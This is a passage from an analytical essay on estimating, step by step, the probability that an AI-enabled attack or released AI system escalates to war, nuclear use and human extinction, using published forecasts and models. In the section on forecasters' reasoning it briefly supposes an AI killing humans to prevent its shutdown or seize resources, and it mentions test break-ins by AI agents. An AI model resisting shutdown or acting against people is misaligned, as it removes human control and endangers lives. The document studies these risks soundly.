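  - No. Do any scattered survivors find each other and rebuild a population?
    - Yes. Exit.
    - No. Extinction.

The survival questions are worded the same after a nuclear war and after the release of the AI system, but the answers may differ. After a nuclear war, survivors face cold and hunger, which ease with time. After the release, they may also face a system that is still operating and could interfere with recovery. The analyst should therefore draw the survival branches once for each event and estimate them separately. "Exit" means only that this chain has ended. A ceasefire leaves two hostile governments with damaged infrastructure, and a new tree could start from there.

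## Estimating the steps from an attack to war and nuclear use

No AI attack has ever led to a great-power war, so analysts can't estimate the probability directly from past cases. They have to start from something related, such as the historical frequency of war, a model of how nuclear war could begin, a published forecast or a record of crises that ended peacefully, and adjust it to fit the step in the tree. The adjustment often affects the estimate more than the starting point does.

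### How often great powers fight

Stephen Clare, who studies great-power war as a danger to humanity's long-term future, focuses on the United States, China, Russia and India. In 2022 he put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. He then calculated the chance of conflict more explicitly and got 45% by 2100. *Great power conflict*, his guide for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance before 2050 at about one in three.

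The 45% estimate starts from the historical rate of war between great powers, which has been about two per century over the past 500 years, or about 2% a year. If that rate still held, the chance of at least one such war in the next 77 years would be 1 − 0.98^77, or about 79%. Clare also considers the possibility that something since 1945 has cut the rate by 80%, to 0.4% a year, which would lower the chance to about 27%.

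To weigh the two rates, he asks how well each explains the 77 years without a great-power war after 1945. Such a run has a 21% chance at 2% a year and a 73% chance at 0.4%. Leaving that run aside, he would have given the constant rate 65% and the lower rate 35%, mainly because countries still compete with no world government above them. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these weights by the chance of the quiet run, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

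- constant rate: 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.14, which becomes 35%
- lower rate: 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.26, which becomes 65%

The forecast is then 0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27%, or about 45%.

Most of the judgement goes into the initial 65%. Reducing it to 40% lowers the forecast to 35%, and increasing it to 80% raises the forecast to 55%. Clare thought that range was probably too narrow. Five forecasters who discussed his figures together arrived at 23.5%.

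Clare estimated how large a war might become using a model from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who fitted a power law to battle deaths since 1816. Under a power law, the chance that a war reaches a given size falls only slowly as the size increases. In Braumoeller's model, any one war has about a 1 in 200 chance of causing twice as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Countries start a war about every two years, so the chance of at least one war that large by 2100 is roughly 18%. Clare reduced this to about 8% to allow for the possibility that wars have become rarer.

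The 1 in 200 figure is wrong for an escalation tree. Braumoeller's model lets any war grow to any size, and Clare objects that a border dispute between Belize and Guatemala is much less likely to grow very large than one between China and India. A tree that starts with an attack on a nuclear-armed state already excludes disputes like the one between Belize and Guatemala. Clare's headline figures suggest a much higher probability. If every war deadlier than the Second World War would be a direct great-power war, then dividing the 10% chance of a war that deadly by the 35% chance of a great-power war gives a 29% chance that a great-power war becomes that deadly.

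### Whether war has become rarer

People who think great-power war has become less likely since 1945 usually cite nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy. Clare finds the evidence that democracy reduces war surprisingly strong but of little use here, because China and Russia are not democracies. Trade probably helps, though one study he cites found that the growth of trade between the United States and China reduced the chance of conflict by only 27%.

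Deterrence is the explanation that matters most for a staged model. According to several studies that Clare draws on, two countries with nuclear weapons seldom go to war with each other but still get into crises and minor clashes. India and Pakistan are an exception, having fought a small war in 1999. An analyst should therefore assign a higher probability to an AI attack leading to a crisis than to that crisis leading to a war, and a tree can reflect this if it has a separate step for each.

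Braumoeller thinks the long peace may be luck. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he argues that the deadliest wars are more ordinary than people suppose. Leaders don't like to lose, so they make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable but end in a catastrophe none of them intended. After adjusting for which pairs of countries are able to fight each other, he finds no clear decline since 1800 in how often countries fight. But his dataset includes only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, and Europe was unusually peaceful then. Comparing that Europe with the whole world today could hide a real decline.

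The record isn't enough to settle the dispute, because a quiet period with a 21% chance of occurring could be luck. For a modeller, the dispute leaves the yearly rate uncertain by a factor of five, between 0.4% and 2%. The effect of an AI attack on that rate is even more uncertain.

Forecasts for particular pairs of countries may suit a tree better, since a tree usually specifies the victim and the suspect. 80,000 Hours reports aggregated forecasts that, as of June 2023, gave a 17% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, 19% for China and India before 2035, and 20% for the United States and Russia before 2050. These fit poorly with the overall estimates. If the first two were independent, the chance of at least one by 2035 would be 33%, which is already Clare's figure for war between any great powers by 2050. The forecasts are also more than three years old, so anyone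 building a model now should look for newer ones.

### A fault tree for nuclear war by mistake

A crisis can turn nuclear without anyone choosing to start a nuclear war. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes the other has already done so. Their preprint, which differs from the published article, sets out most of the inputs. They work backward from the launch, as engineers do from a reactor failure, using the American procedure for handling a warning:

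1. A satellite or radar reports a possible missile, and operators hold a Missile Display Conference to check it.
2. If another kind of sensor confirms the report, officers call a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If the officers have high confidence in the threat, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president.
4. The president decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles would arrive.

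Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia follow equivalent procedures, requiring signals from both satellites and radar in calm times but from only one of the two in a crisis. During a crisis, an alarm that operators can't explain in time could therefore go almost straight to the leaders. A terrorist nuclear explosion that resembled an attack by the other country could also start the sequence.

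The usual fault-tree arithmetic applies, with yearly rates in place of probabilities for the starting events. With three kinds of false alarm, the yearly rate of mistaken launches is

x = x₁p₁ + x₂p₂ + x₃p₃,

where each x is how often that kind of alarm occurs and each p is the probability that everything else then goes wrong. The chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − e^(−x).

| Input | Values used | Where they come from |
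|---|---|---|
| US–Russia crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years, as Hellman counted them |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Alarms that reach step 1 | 43 to 255 a year in each country | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Alarms that reach step 2 | None or two a year in each country | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Time for leaders to decide | Effectively none to just over 20 minutes | Earlier studies of missile flight times |
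| Launch at step 4 | A spread of probabilities, weighted towards low ones | No launch in the recorded cases |

The middle value for first-stage alarms is 149 a year in each country, or about 18 across both countries during a three-week crisis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that operators fail to explain one alarm in twenty before time runs out, and leaders respond to one in four of those by launching. The expected number of mistaken launches per crisis is then 18 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.22, which means about a 20% chance of at least one. With a 2% chance of a crisis each year, crises alone contribute about a 0.4% annual chance of a mistaken launch.

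Barrett and colleagues ran their model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range. The average chance of inadvertent nuclear war was 2% a year, the median was 0.9%, and 90% of the results lay between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1%. So crises account for about half the risk, although with these inputs the two countries are in crisis less than 0.2% of the time.

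The model is weakest at the step where leaders decide whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues know of one false alarm that reached this stage, in 1995, when Russian warning systems mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, and nobody launched. To estimate the probability of a launch, they start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then update on the cases without a launch. After n such cases, the average of the resulting distribution is 1/(n + 2), so one case gives an average of one in three, and no cases would give one in two. The one-in-three figure therefore comes mostly from the starting assumption, not from leaders' past decisions.

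They acknowledge this, along with the age of the alarm data and their simple extrapolation from the Cold War. They suspect that some of their inputs are too high, but the model also leaves out many ways of failing, which could make the total too low. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to particular values.

#### Using the model after an attack

An escalation tree needs the chance of nuclear war given a crisis, which the preprint doesn't report. Dividing the crisis-only average of 1% a year by the average chance of a crisis, about 2.7% a year, gives a rough estimate of around one in three. Because the 1% is rounded, the result could be anything from a fifth to a half. The estimate is probably too high, since it relies on the same generous assumption about leaders, and it applies to a crisis on the scale of Cuba. Using 2% for this step would be a mistake,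 because that is the risk in an average year rather than during a crisis.

A cyberattack could enter this fault tree by disabling sensors. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that American officers worried an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and would have treated it as a sign of attack during a nuclear crisis. They also quote an account of Russian military doctrine under which an attack on key parts of the warning or command systems could lead Russia to consider a first strike. An AI-enabled attack that disabled a radar station would therefore itself count as a warning sign.

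The terrorism branch of Barrett and colleagues' model contributes little to the total yearly risk because they expect such attacks to be rare. Once an analyst takes the attack as given, the risk depends on how often leaders would mistake it for something else, so a branch shouldn't be dropped from a conditional model just because it adds little to the yearly risk.

A later paper from RAND uses simple fault trees for three pathways to inadvertent nuclear conflict. It notes that the United States does not appear to use any method consistently to assess this risk.

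### Fourteen ways into nuclear war

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) is meant to cover every way one state could attack another with nuclear weapons, on purpose or by mistake. It excludes terrorism, accidents and unauthorised explosions unless they lead to a war between states. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the model, a state starts the war intentionally in six of its 14 scenarios and believes it is retaliating in the other eight. The scenarios also differ in whether a conventional war comes first, whether a state escalates on purpose, and whether a false alarm or a nuclear explosion outside war is involved.

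Baum and colleagues' model is useful as a checklist for finding missing branches. The example tree in the previous section allows nuclear use only after one side starts to lose a conventional war, but their model also includes crises that turn nuclear without one. A tree built around a cyberattack should have a branch for such crises.

The inputs would be the rates of the starting events and the conditional probabilities of the steps that follow, and the outputs would be a probability for each scenario and a total. Baum and colleagues don't estimate these numbers because they think doing so now would require a lot of guesswork and probably give very wrong answers. Instead, they provide a dataset of 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, from the Second World War to the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018.

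They also describe how a state comes to use nuclear weapons. At any time, the state has some inclination to use them, which rises with international tension and false alarms, and it uses them if that inclination exceeds a threshold. The inclination and the threshold are both uncertain, so the probability of use is the probability that the first exceeds the second.

In an invented example, the inclination is normally distributed around 2, in arbitrary units, and the threshold around 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of crossing the threshold is then 1.7%. If an attack raises the average inclination to 3.5, the chance rises to 14%. The attack closes only half the gap between the two averages but makes crossing more than eight times as likely. Jumps of this size are plausible when the starting probability is low, which is some reason to take large multipliers seriously in a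 staged model.

### What forecasters expect once a war has begun

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats the escalation of a conventional conflict into nuclear war and the escalation of a limited nuclear war into an all-out one as separate steps. A model should do the same, because leaders still have a chance to stop after the first nuclear explosion.

Forecasts on Metaculus give a rough idea of both. In March 2023, when 80,000 Hours collected them, they stood at:

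- 31% for at least one nuclear detonation in war by 2050
- 11% for a global thermonuclear war by 2070, meaning at least three countries each using 10 or more sizeable warheads abroad, or two countries each using 50 or more
- 20% for a third world war before 2050, with over 10 million deaths
- a median date of 2048 for the next war between any two of the ten biggest military spenders

The forecasts cover periods of different lengths, so an analyst has to convert each to a yearly rate before comparing them. Assuming constant rates, they come to about 1.4%, 0.25%, 0.83% and 2.8% a year. Dividing the thermonuclear rate (0.25%) by the rate of any nuclear use (1.4%) gives the share of first uses that would grow into a general exchange on these forecasts, about 18%.

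The estimated chance that a war becomes thermonuclear depends on which wars are counted. Dividing the rate of thermonuclear war by the rate of a third world war gives 30%, and dividing it by the rate of any war between big military spenders gives 9%. Both are upper limits, since some thermonuclear wars might not begin as the kind of war being counted. The 30% figure is less suitable for an escalation tree because the definition of a third world war requires 10 million deaths, and a war that nobody escalated would rarely kill that many people.

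Ratios between these forecasts are rough guides at best, because different people answered the questions and may never have compared their answers. On the same date, forecasters gave a 31% chance of a non-test nuclear detonation before 2035 and the same chance of a detonation in war by 2050. Both numbers could be right only if forecasters expected many accidents or terrorist bombs.

### From a yearly rate to a probability given an attack

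The first task is to turn Clare's 35% by 2100 into a yearly rate, the form in which Hellman states the risk of nuclear war. If the rate r is constant over the 78 years from 2022, then

(1 − r)^78 = 0.65, so r = 0.55%.

Suppose that an AI attack multiplies this rate by ten for two years. The rate becomes 5.5% a year, and the chance of war during those two years is

1 − (1 − 0.055)² = 10.7%,

or about 10%. Without the attack it would have been 1.1%. The arithmetic is simple, and the factor of ten is a guess. The table shows what happens when the guess changes, using each of Clare's estimates.

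| Attack multiplies the rate by | 35% by 2100 (0.55% a year) | 45% by 2100 (0.77% a year) | One in three by 2050 (1.5% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | 11% | 15% | 28% |
| 30 | 30% | 41% | 69% |

The estimate changes by a factor of two or three across a row, where the base rate varies, but by up to almost thirty down a column, where the multiplier varies. Choosing the multiplier carefully is therefore a better use of an analyst's time than refining the base rate.

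One way to check the multiplier is to calculate what share of great-power wars it implies would begin within two years after an AI attack. If AI attacks of this kind have a 1% chance of happening each year, those two-year periods make up about 2% of the time. A multiplier of 10 then implies that about 17% of great-power wars begin in those periods, and a multiplier of 100 implies that 67% do. Someone who thinks most such wars would start over Taiwan or a disputed border, with no AI attack in the previous two years, can't consistently accept a multiplier of 100.

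Barrett and colleagues' results can also be used to check how much an AI attack would raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Crises account for about half of their estimated risk and happen about once every 37 years on average, so one crisis carries about as much risk as 37 calm years. An average year, which includes some crisis risk, carries about as much risk as two calm years. If an AI attack were certain to cause a crisis on the scale of Cuba within two years, it would add 37 calm years' worth of risk to the usual four, multiplying the risk over those two years by about 10. If it had an even chance of causing one, the multiplier would be between five and six. These multipliers apply only to inadvertent nuclear war, and they depend on the assumption that leaders might believe a false alarm in calm times. Still, the calculation lets people debate how likely such an attack is to cause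 a crisis as bad as that of October 1962, instead of debating an abstract multiplier.

The multiplier also has to match the branch of the tree where it is used. A factor of ten for any AI attack is an average over attacks that the government blames on a rival and attacks that it doesn't. If it blames a rival one time in five, and the risk of war otherwise stays the same, the multiplier after a false accusation has to be 46 for the average to be ten. That gives a 44% chance of war over two years. A tree that already has a branch for blame should use 46 on that branch, because using ten would count the chance of blame twice. If investigators traced the attack to an AI system that no state controlled, the multiplier might be less than one, since the rivals would have a common enemy.

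Two years is also a guess, as is the assumption that the published base rate mostly leaves out AI attacks. Clare's later estimate does consider AI, and he suggests that a country might strike first if it feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from it. If a forecaster had already allowed for AI-enabled attacks, the published rate would include part of their effect, and the rate without an attack would be slightly lower.

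### What a run of near misses shows

Many crises have ended without war, and a modeller might hope to estimate the escalation step from them directly. Suppose that 20 serious incidents between rival states have occurred and none has escalated. If each had the same probability p of escalating, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 would stop is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives

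p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

With 20 quiet cases, the 95% upper bound on the true probability p is about 14%. If p were higher, a run of 20 quiet cases would happen less than 5% of the time. The same record is compatible with a p of 10%, 1% or almost zero, so the bound is not an estimate of p.

Barrett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without an inadvertent nuclear war, which gives an upper bound of 8% a year. Their own average of 2% is well below that bound, but they admit that many readers would find even 8% too high, which limits the test's usefulness. Hellman counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence starting in 1955, which would lower the bound to 4.4%. Showing that an escalation probability was below 1% would take about 300 cases without escalation, far more than anyone has for crises between nuclear powers.

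The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the cases are alike. If only five of the 20 incidents ever had a realistic chance of escalating, the bound for incidents of that kind is 45%, and if only one did, it is 95%. The cases also have to be independent, and they are not if several happened during one crisis under the same leaders. Governments may also have learned from earlier scares, in which case old incidents overstate today's risk.

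Historians disagree about which incidents were dangerous. Baum and colleagues cite one study finding that many came close to nuclear war and another finding that none has since the Second World War. One disputed case is the Soviet submarine in the Cuban missile crisis, where Vasili Arkhipov is supposed to have prevented a nuclear launch. According to another account they cite, Arkhipov did help to calm the captain, but the submarine was never close to firing.

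We can learn more from such cases by identifying which steps each one reached. In another incident from the same crisis, on 27 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because its pilot made a navigation error near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The pilot corrected his course before they met. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, asked Kennedy whether the flight was a provocation. In a tree, this incident passed the steps "intrusion during a crisis" and "both sides send fighters" and stopped at "the fighters meet". It is evidence about those three steps, but not about whether Kennedy or Khrushchev would have stopped after an exchange of fire, because events never got that far.

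Most of the AI incidents of 2026 do not belong in a sample of escalations that stopped. An incident belongs there only if a state suffered serious harm, it could plausibly blame a rival, and its leaders had to decide how to respond. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers during a test meets none of these conditions. Such a break-in may still be good evidence of how often the first event happens, or of how quickly engineers can contain a system. But adding 30 break-ins to the 20 serious incidents would lower the upper bound from 14% to 6%, even though they provide no evidence of how a government behaves when its power grid fails.

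## Estimating the step from mass death to extinction

Analysts can count wars, crises and false alarms to estimate the earlier steps, but they have no past cases to count for the last one. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, according to 80,000 Hours, and Genghis Khan's conquests killed perhaps 9.5% over two decades. Neither reached the forecasters' threshold of 10% within five years. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that extinction would require events that have historically been very improbable or have never happened. Most published numbers for this step therefore come from forecasts.

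### Dividing one forecast by another

A fall to 5,000 people before 2100 would first cross the 10% threshold, as it would the 95% threshold, so a forecaster's P(E|C) is their probability of extinction divided by their probability of catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected both numbers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts from various fields and 89 superforecasters, who had records of accurate prediction on mostly short-range political and economic questions. Over four stages they made forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. For each threat they estimated the chance of a catastrophe, with the usual 10% threshold, and the chance that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. The table shows the group medians for 2100. The AI and pathogen figures come from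 Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, and the nuclear figures come from the Institute's own account.

| Threat and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

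Forecasters in the tournament were not asked how likely extinction would be after a catastrophe, so the last column divides the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast. The result can differ greatly from the median of the forecasters' own ratios. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.2%. Their own ratios are 50%, 1% and 2%, with a median of 2%, but dividing the median extinction forecast (0.2%) by the median catastrophe forecast (2%) gives 10%. Someone who trusted all three equally would average each set of forecasts before dividing and get 5.5%. The individual forecasts, where available, are a better basis for the estimate than the medians.

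The ratios also grow with the time allowed. The superforecasters' ratio for AI is 1% for a 2030 deadline, 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100. An expectation that AI will become more capable may not fully explain this, because their nuclear ratio also rises, from 0.2% to 0.5% to 2%. They expected the world's stock of warheads to grow only from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. Part of the explanation is probably the deadline itself. If a war in 2048 led to extinction in 2055, it would count by 2050 as a catastrophe but not as an extinction. Even the 2100 ratios leave out extinctions that happen after 2100, and for that reason they are slightly low for a model that follows the survivors for a century.

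### How far to trust the tournament

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other forecasters will say. Those who did this best gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the AI ratio was 5% for the 16 superforecasters and 8% for the five experts, compared with 18% and 25% for the full groups. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and that they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts together. There is also little evidence that skill at reciprocal scoring carries over to events decades away.

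Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence for what they already believed because they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were. The experts may also have been an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been interested in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

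One of the superforecasters' short-range AI forecasts already looks wrong. Their median for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about $60 million, though with a wide margin of error. That favours the experts, but this is a single question, and forecasts of slow progress tend to be proved wrong sooner than forecasts of fast progress. It is also mainly evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Superforecasters who underestimated the speed of progress might also have underestimated how dangerous AI would be during a catastrophe, which would make 18% too low, but the cost of a training run is weak evidence for that.

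Estimates of small probabilities are also sensitive to wording. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% under one wording and one in 15 million under another, which gave different example probabilities or asked for odds instead of percentages. Experts are presumably less suggestible, but few people have practice in estimating numbers as small as the ratio's numerator, and an error in it produces a proportional error in P(E|C).

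### Metaculus's chain of questions

The Ragnarök series breaks the forecast into linked questions. The first is whether the population will fall by at least 10% within five years before 2100, and the forecast was 30% in a Metaculus copy from December 2024. The next is whether AI would be the cause, which was at 25% on Metaculus in June 2026. The last is whether an AI catastrophe would cut the population by 95% or more, which was at 30% on Metaculus in November 2025. The product is about 2%, although the three numbers come from different dates and different sets of people. lbiii (2024) asked the site's users directly about a stricter end point, a population below 5,000, in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, and the forecast from 76 of them was also 2%.

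In September 2023 the series' developer published a snapshot that weights each forecaster by their record:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | 95% fall by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |

Fifteen months earlier, the AI figures were 3.06% and 1.56%, a ratio of 51%. Forecasters had since doubled their estimate of the danger, but their view of how likely an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction had changed little.

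The Metaculus forecast on the direct question about AI has been far less stable. It was 68% with 226 forecasters in an early copy, 57% with 230 in a copy from late 2024, and 30% with 309 by November 2025. The first drop, of eleven points, came while only four more people joined. A modeller who copied the forecast in late 2024 would have got nearly twice the extinction risk of one who copied it a year later. The equivalent forecasts were 5% for nuclear war and 8% for a biological catastrophe. All of these questions concern a 95% fall in population, so the forecasts are too high for extinction itself.

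### Which AI catastrophe the forecasters had in mind

The AI ratio is about 4 to 26 times the nuclear ratio in these comparisons, most likely because forecasters picture an AI system that keeps acting against the survivors.

The tournament teams' written arguments fit this reading. People who thought extinction implausible said that the logistics would be extremely hard, and that millions live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. People who thought it plausible suggested that an AI might kill humans to prevent them from shutting it down, use up resources they need, or make the environment unlivable for them. They also suggested that humans might die as collateral damage in fighting between AI systems. In each case the AI is still active after the first billion deaths, so unlike with a nuclear warhead that has already gone off, whether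 it would kill an island community depends on its aims and abilities.

An AI that people use as a tool in an attack is more like a warhead, which does nothing further after the attack. If a group uses AI to find flaws in a country's power grid and a war follows, the survivors' chances after the attack depend on weapons, weather, disease and other people. The forecasters' estimate of 18% or 25% averages such cases with those in which the AI continues to act.

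Let A be a catastrophe in which an AI keeps acting against people and H one in which humans used AI as a tool. If every AI catastrophe is one or the other,

P(E|C) = P(A|C) × P(E|A) + P(H|C) × P(E|H).

In a hypothetical set of 100 AI catastrophes, the AI keeps acting afterward in 60, and 24 of those (40%) end in extinction. In the other 40, people used AI as a tool, and one of those (2.5%) ends in extinction. The total is 25 out of 100, which matches the AI experts' ratio. If an analyst used that 25% for the last branch of a tree that began with people using AI to attack, the estimate would be ten times too high.

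A forecaster who used the same 40% and 2.5% but expected the AI to carry on in only 41 cases out of 100 would get about 18%, the superforecasters' ratio. So two groups could agree about each kind of catastrophe and still report different ratios. If more forecasters began to think of misuse between 2024 and 2025, that could also explain some of the fall on Metaculus, though we can't confirm this from the site's numbers.

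The overall probability of extinction can't be split into separate probabilities for when the AI carries on and when it stops. Someone who reports 25% overall and expects the AI to carry on 60% of the time might believe 40% and 2.5% respectively, or about 42% and zero, or 25% for both. P(E|H) therefore needs its own estimate, and the most sensible basis is whatever would still be killing people after the attack. If the attack leads to nuclear war, the nuclear ratios of 2% to 7% are a better start than estimates for AI catastrophes. If AI helps someone make a pathogen, the superforecasters' 1% and Metaculus's 8% (for a 95% fall in population) give a rough range, although an AI-designed pathogen might be worse than the ones forecasters had in mind.

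A chain can pass from one kind of catastrophe to the other. Suppose that a human attack leads to a devastating war and that in one such war out of ten the losing side releases an AI system that turns on everybody. With a 2% chance of extinction after the other nine and 40% after the tenth,

P(E|war) = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%.

The release accounts for 4 of those 5.8 percentage points. A modeller with these estimates should spend more time on the one-in-ten figure than on estimating whether people would survive a nuclear war.

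### Extrapolating from the sizes of past wars

Estimates can use the record of wars instead of forecasts, but Stephen Clare and Vasco Grilo have disagreed at length about the result. Clare put the chance of an extinction-level war by 2100 at between 0.1% and 1%. His later guide for 80,000 Hours gives a 0.05% to 2% chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe of any kind over the next century.

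The upper end comes from Braumoeller's power law, which gives any single war at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing as many soldiers as there are people alive. Over a century with fifty wars, the risk of at least one such war would be 1.5%. Clare thinks that is too high, because such a war would be over 100 times the size of the Second World War and almost any leader would want to stop before killing everyone. He also sees reasons it might be too low, since the data include nineteenth-century wars fought with cannons and horses and leave out civilian deaths.

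Grilo used the same records, which cover 1816 to 2014, but measured annual combatant deaths as a share of the world's population. He kept the worst tenth of years, fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to them, and assumed that one civilian dies for every combatant. The 100 best fits gave a median extinction risk of 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or one in about 16 trillion. Clare's estimate is equivalent to about one in 8,000 a year, nine orders of magnitude higher.

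Almost all of that gap comes from the shape of the curve beyond the largest war on record, rather than from the data. When Grilo fitted a power law, as Braumoeller had, he got nearly the same yearly risk as Clare. Grilo objects that a power law ignores the size of the world's population. It gives the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion the same probability as the step from 8 billion to 80 billion, even though the second step is impossible. Any realistic curve must bend downwards before it reaches impossible death tolls, and there are already hints of a bend in the wars on record.

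Clare replies that the power law at least has some theory behind it, while most of the 111 alternatives are just curves that fit the data. He also thinks that globalisation and new weapons have changed how large a war can become, so past and future wars don't belong to the same distribution. Grilo answers that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen by 89% since 1962, and that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend over six centuries.

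Other critics objected to the use of the median. If the 100 curves are rival hypotheses and each is equally likely to be right, the probability of extinction is their average, which is 0.13% a year, ten times higher than Clare's figure. Grilo thinks a few extreme curves shouldn't outweigh all the rest. He has a point about the weights, but the remedy is to give implausible curves less weight and then take the average, rather than take the median, which amounts to ignoring them.

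Aaron Clauset, who has published on the statistics of wars, told Grilo that nobody should believe such calculations in the extreme tail. Grilo mostly agrees. He calls his figure a starting point that could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and says weapons technology and the indirect effects of war might justify a much higher estimate. A staged model consists largely of indirect effects. Grilo also doesn't extend the method to AI, which he compares to a new species that humans have had no chance to adapt to.

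Their most useful exchange was about P(E|C). Grilo calculated that a curve giving roughly Clare's yearly risk also implies a 14.8% chance of extinction in any year when war kills at least a tenth of humanity, which he found far too high. Clare found it high but not ludicrous, and conceded that his own estimate might be about ten times too high.

| Source | Yearly chance that a tenth of humanity dies | Extinction, given that |
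|---|---|---|
| Power law, fitted by Grilo | 0.08% | 14.8% |
| A thinner-tailed curve, fitted by Grilo | 0.002% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The yearly chances in the first two rows are Grilo's extinction risks divided by his conditional extinction risks, and the third converts the tournament's 4% by 2100 to a constant yearly rate. The superforecasters' estimate of how often a catastrophe happens is close to the power law's, but their estimate of how often one ends in extinction is closer to the thinner curve's. That combination seems more believable than either curve, because a curve fitted to the wars since 1816 can hardly reflect the very large wars that nuclear weapons make possible, and killing the last survivors is a different problem from killing the first billion people.

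The estimate also depends heavily on which weapons the analyst counts. In the discussion of *How bad could a war get*, one participant sees no strong technological reason to think that the distribution of war sizes continues as far as extinction. The reply was that the question had been what risk remained after setting aside nuclear, biological and AI weapons, which are the weapons an escalation model is about.

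### From a nuclear exchange to famine

The nuclear ratios are conditional on a tenth of humanity having died, but an escalation model usually reaches nuclear use first. The model must therefore also include the probability that a nuclear exchange kills a tenth of humanity. Many tournament forecasters thought it hard to kill that many people without either a large number of warheads aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. If half of all exchanges killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of extinction given an exchange would be half the ratio, or about 0.9% for superforecasters and 3.4% for nuclear experts.

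Nuclear winter was the main source of disagreement about nuclear extinction in the tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasts support this, as nuclear experts thought a catastrophe twice as likely as superforecasters did, but extinction after a catastrophe almost four times as likely. Some participants believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would.

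The models have not been tested, and their results depend on how many weapons explode, of what type, where, and in which season. Modellers also have to decide how well soot from volcanic eruptions represents soot from burning cities. One team noted that much of the research seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control, but said it couldn't tell whether the campaigning led to the frightening results or the other way round.

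Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied nuclear war and recovery from collapse, took the published research at face value and estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. Clare would lower this to around 5% because the research is controversial.

These estimates allow a check on the tournament's. Suppose that nuclear war could cause extinction only through a severe winter. To arrive at 0.9% per exchange, a severe winter with a probability of 5% to 11% would have to end in extinction between 8% and 19% of the time. To arrive at the experts' 3.4%, it would have to do so between 31% and 69% of the time. The experts must think severe winters much likelier than Rodriguez does, or think that people would cope with them very badly. (The answer scales with the invented one-half, so an analyst should substitute their own figure.)

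Grilo estimated the nuclear extinction risk separately, at 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Over the rest of the century, that is about four orders of magnitude below the superforecasters' 0.074%, the lower of the two tournament figures.

### How few people could recover

Rodriguez asked what would happen to the survivors of a collapse, and she is more optimistic than most people expect. Consider a disaster that kills 99.99% of humanity and leaves 800,000 people. If they live in 80 separate groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is

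0.9⁸⁰ = 0.02%,

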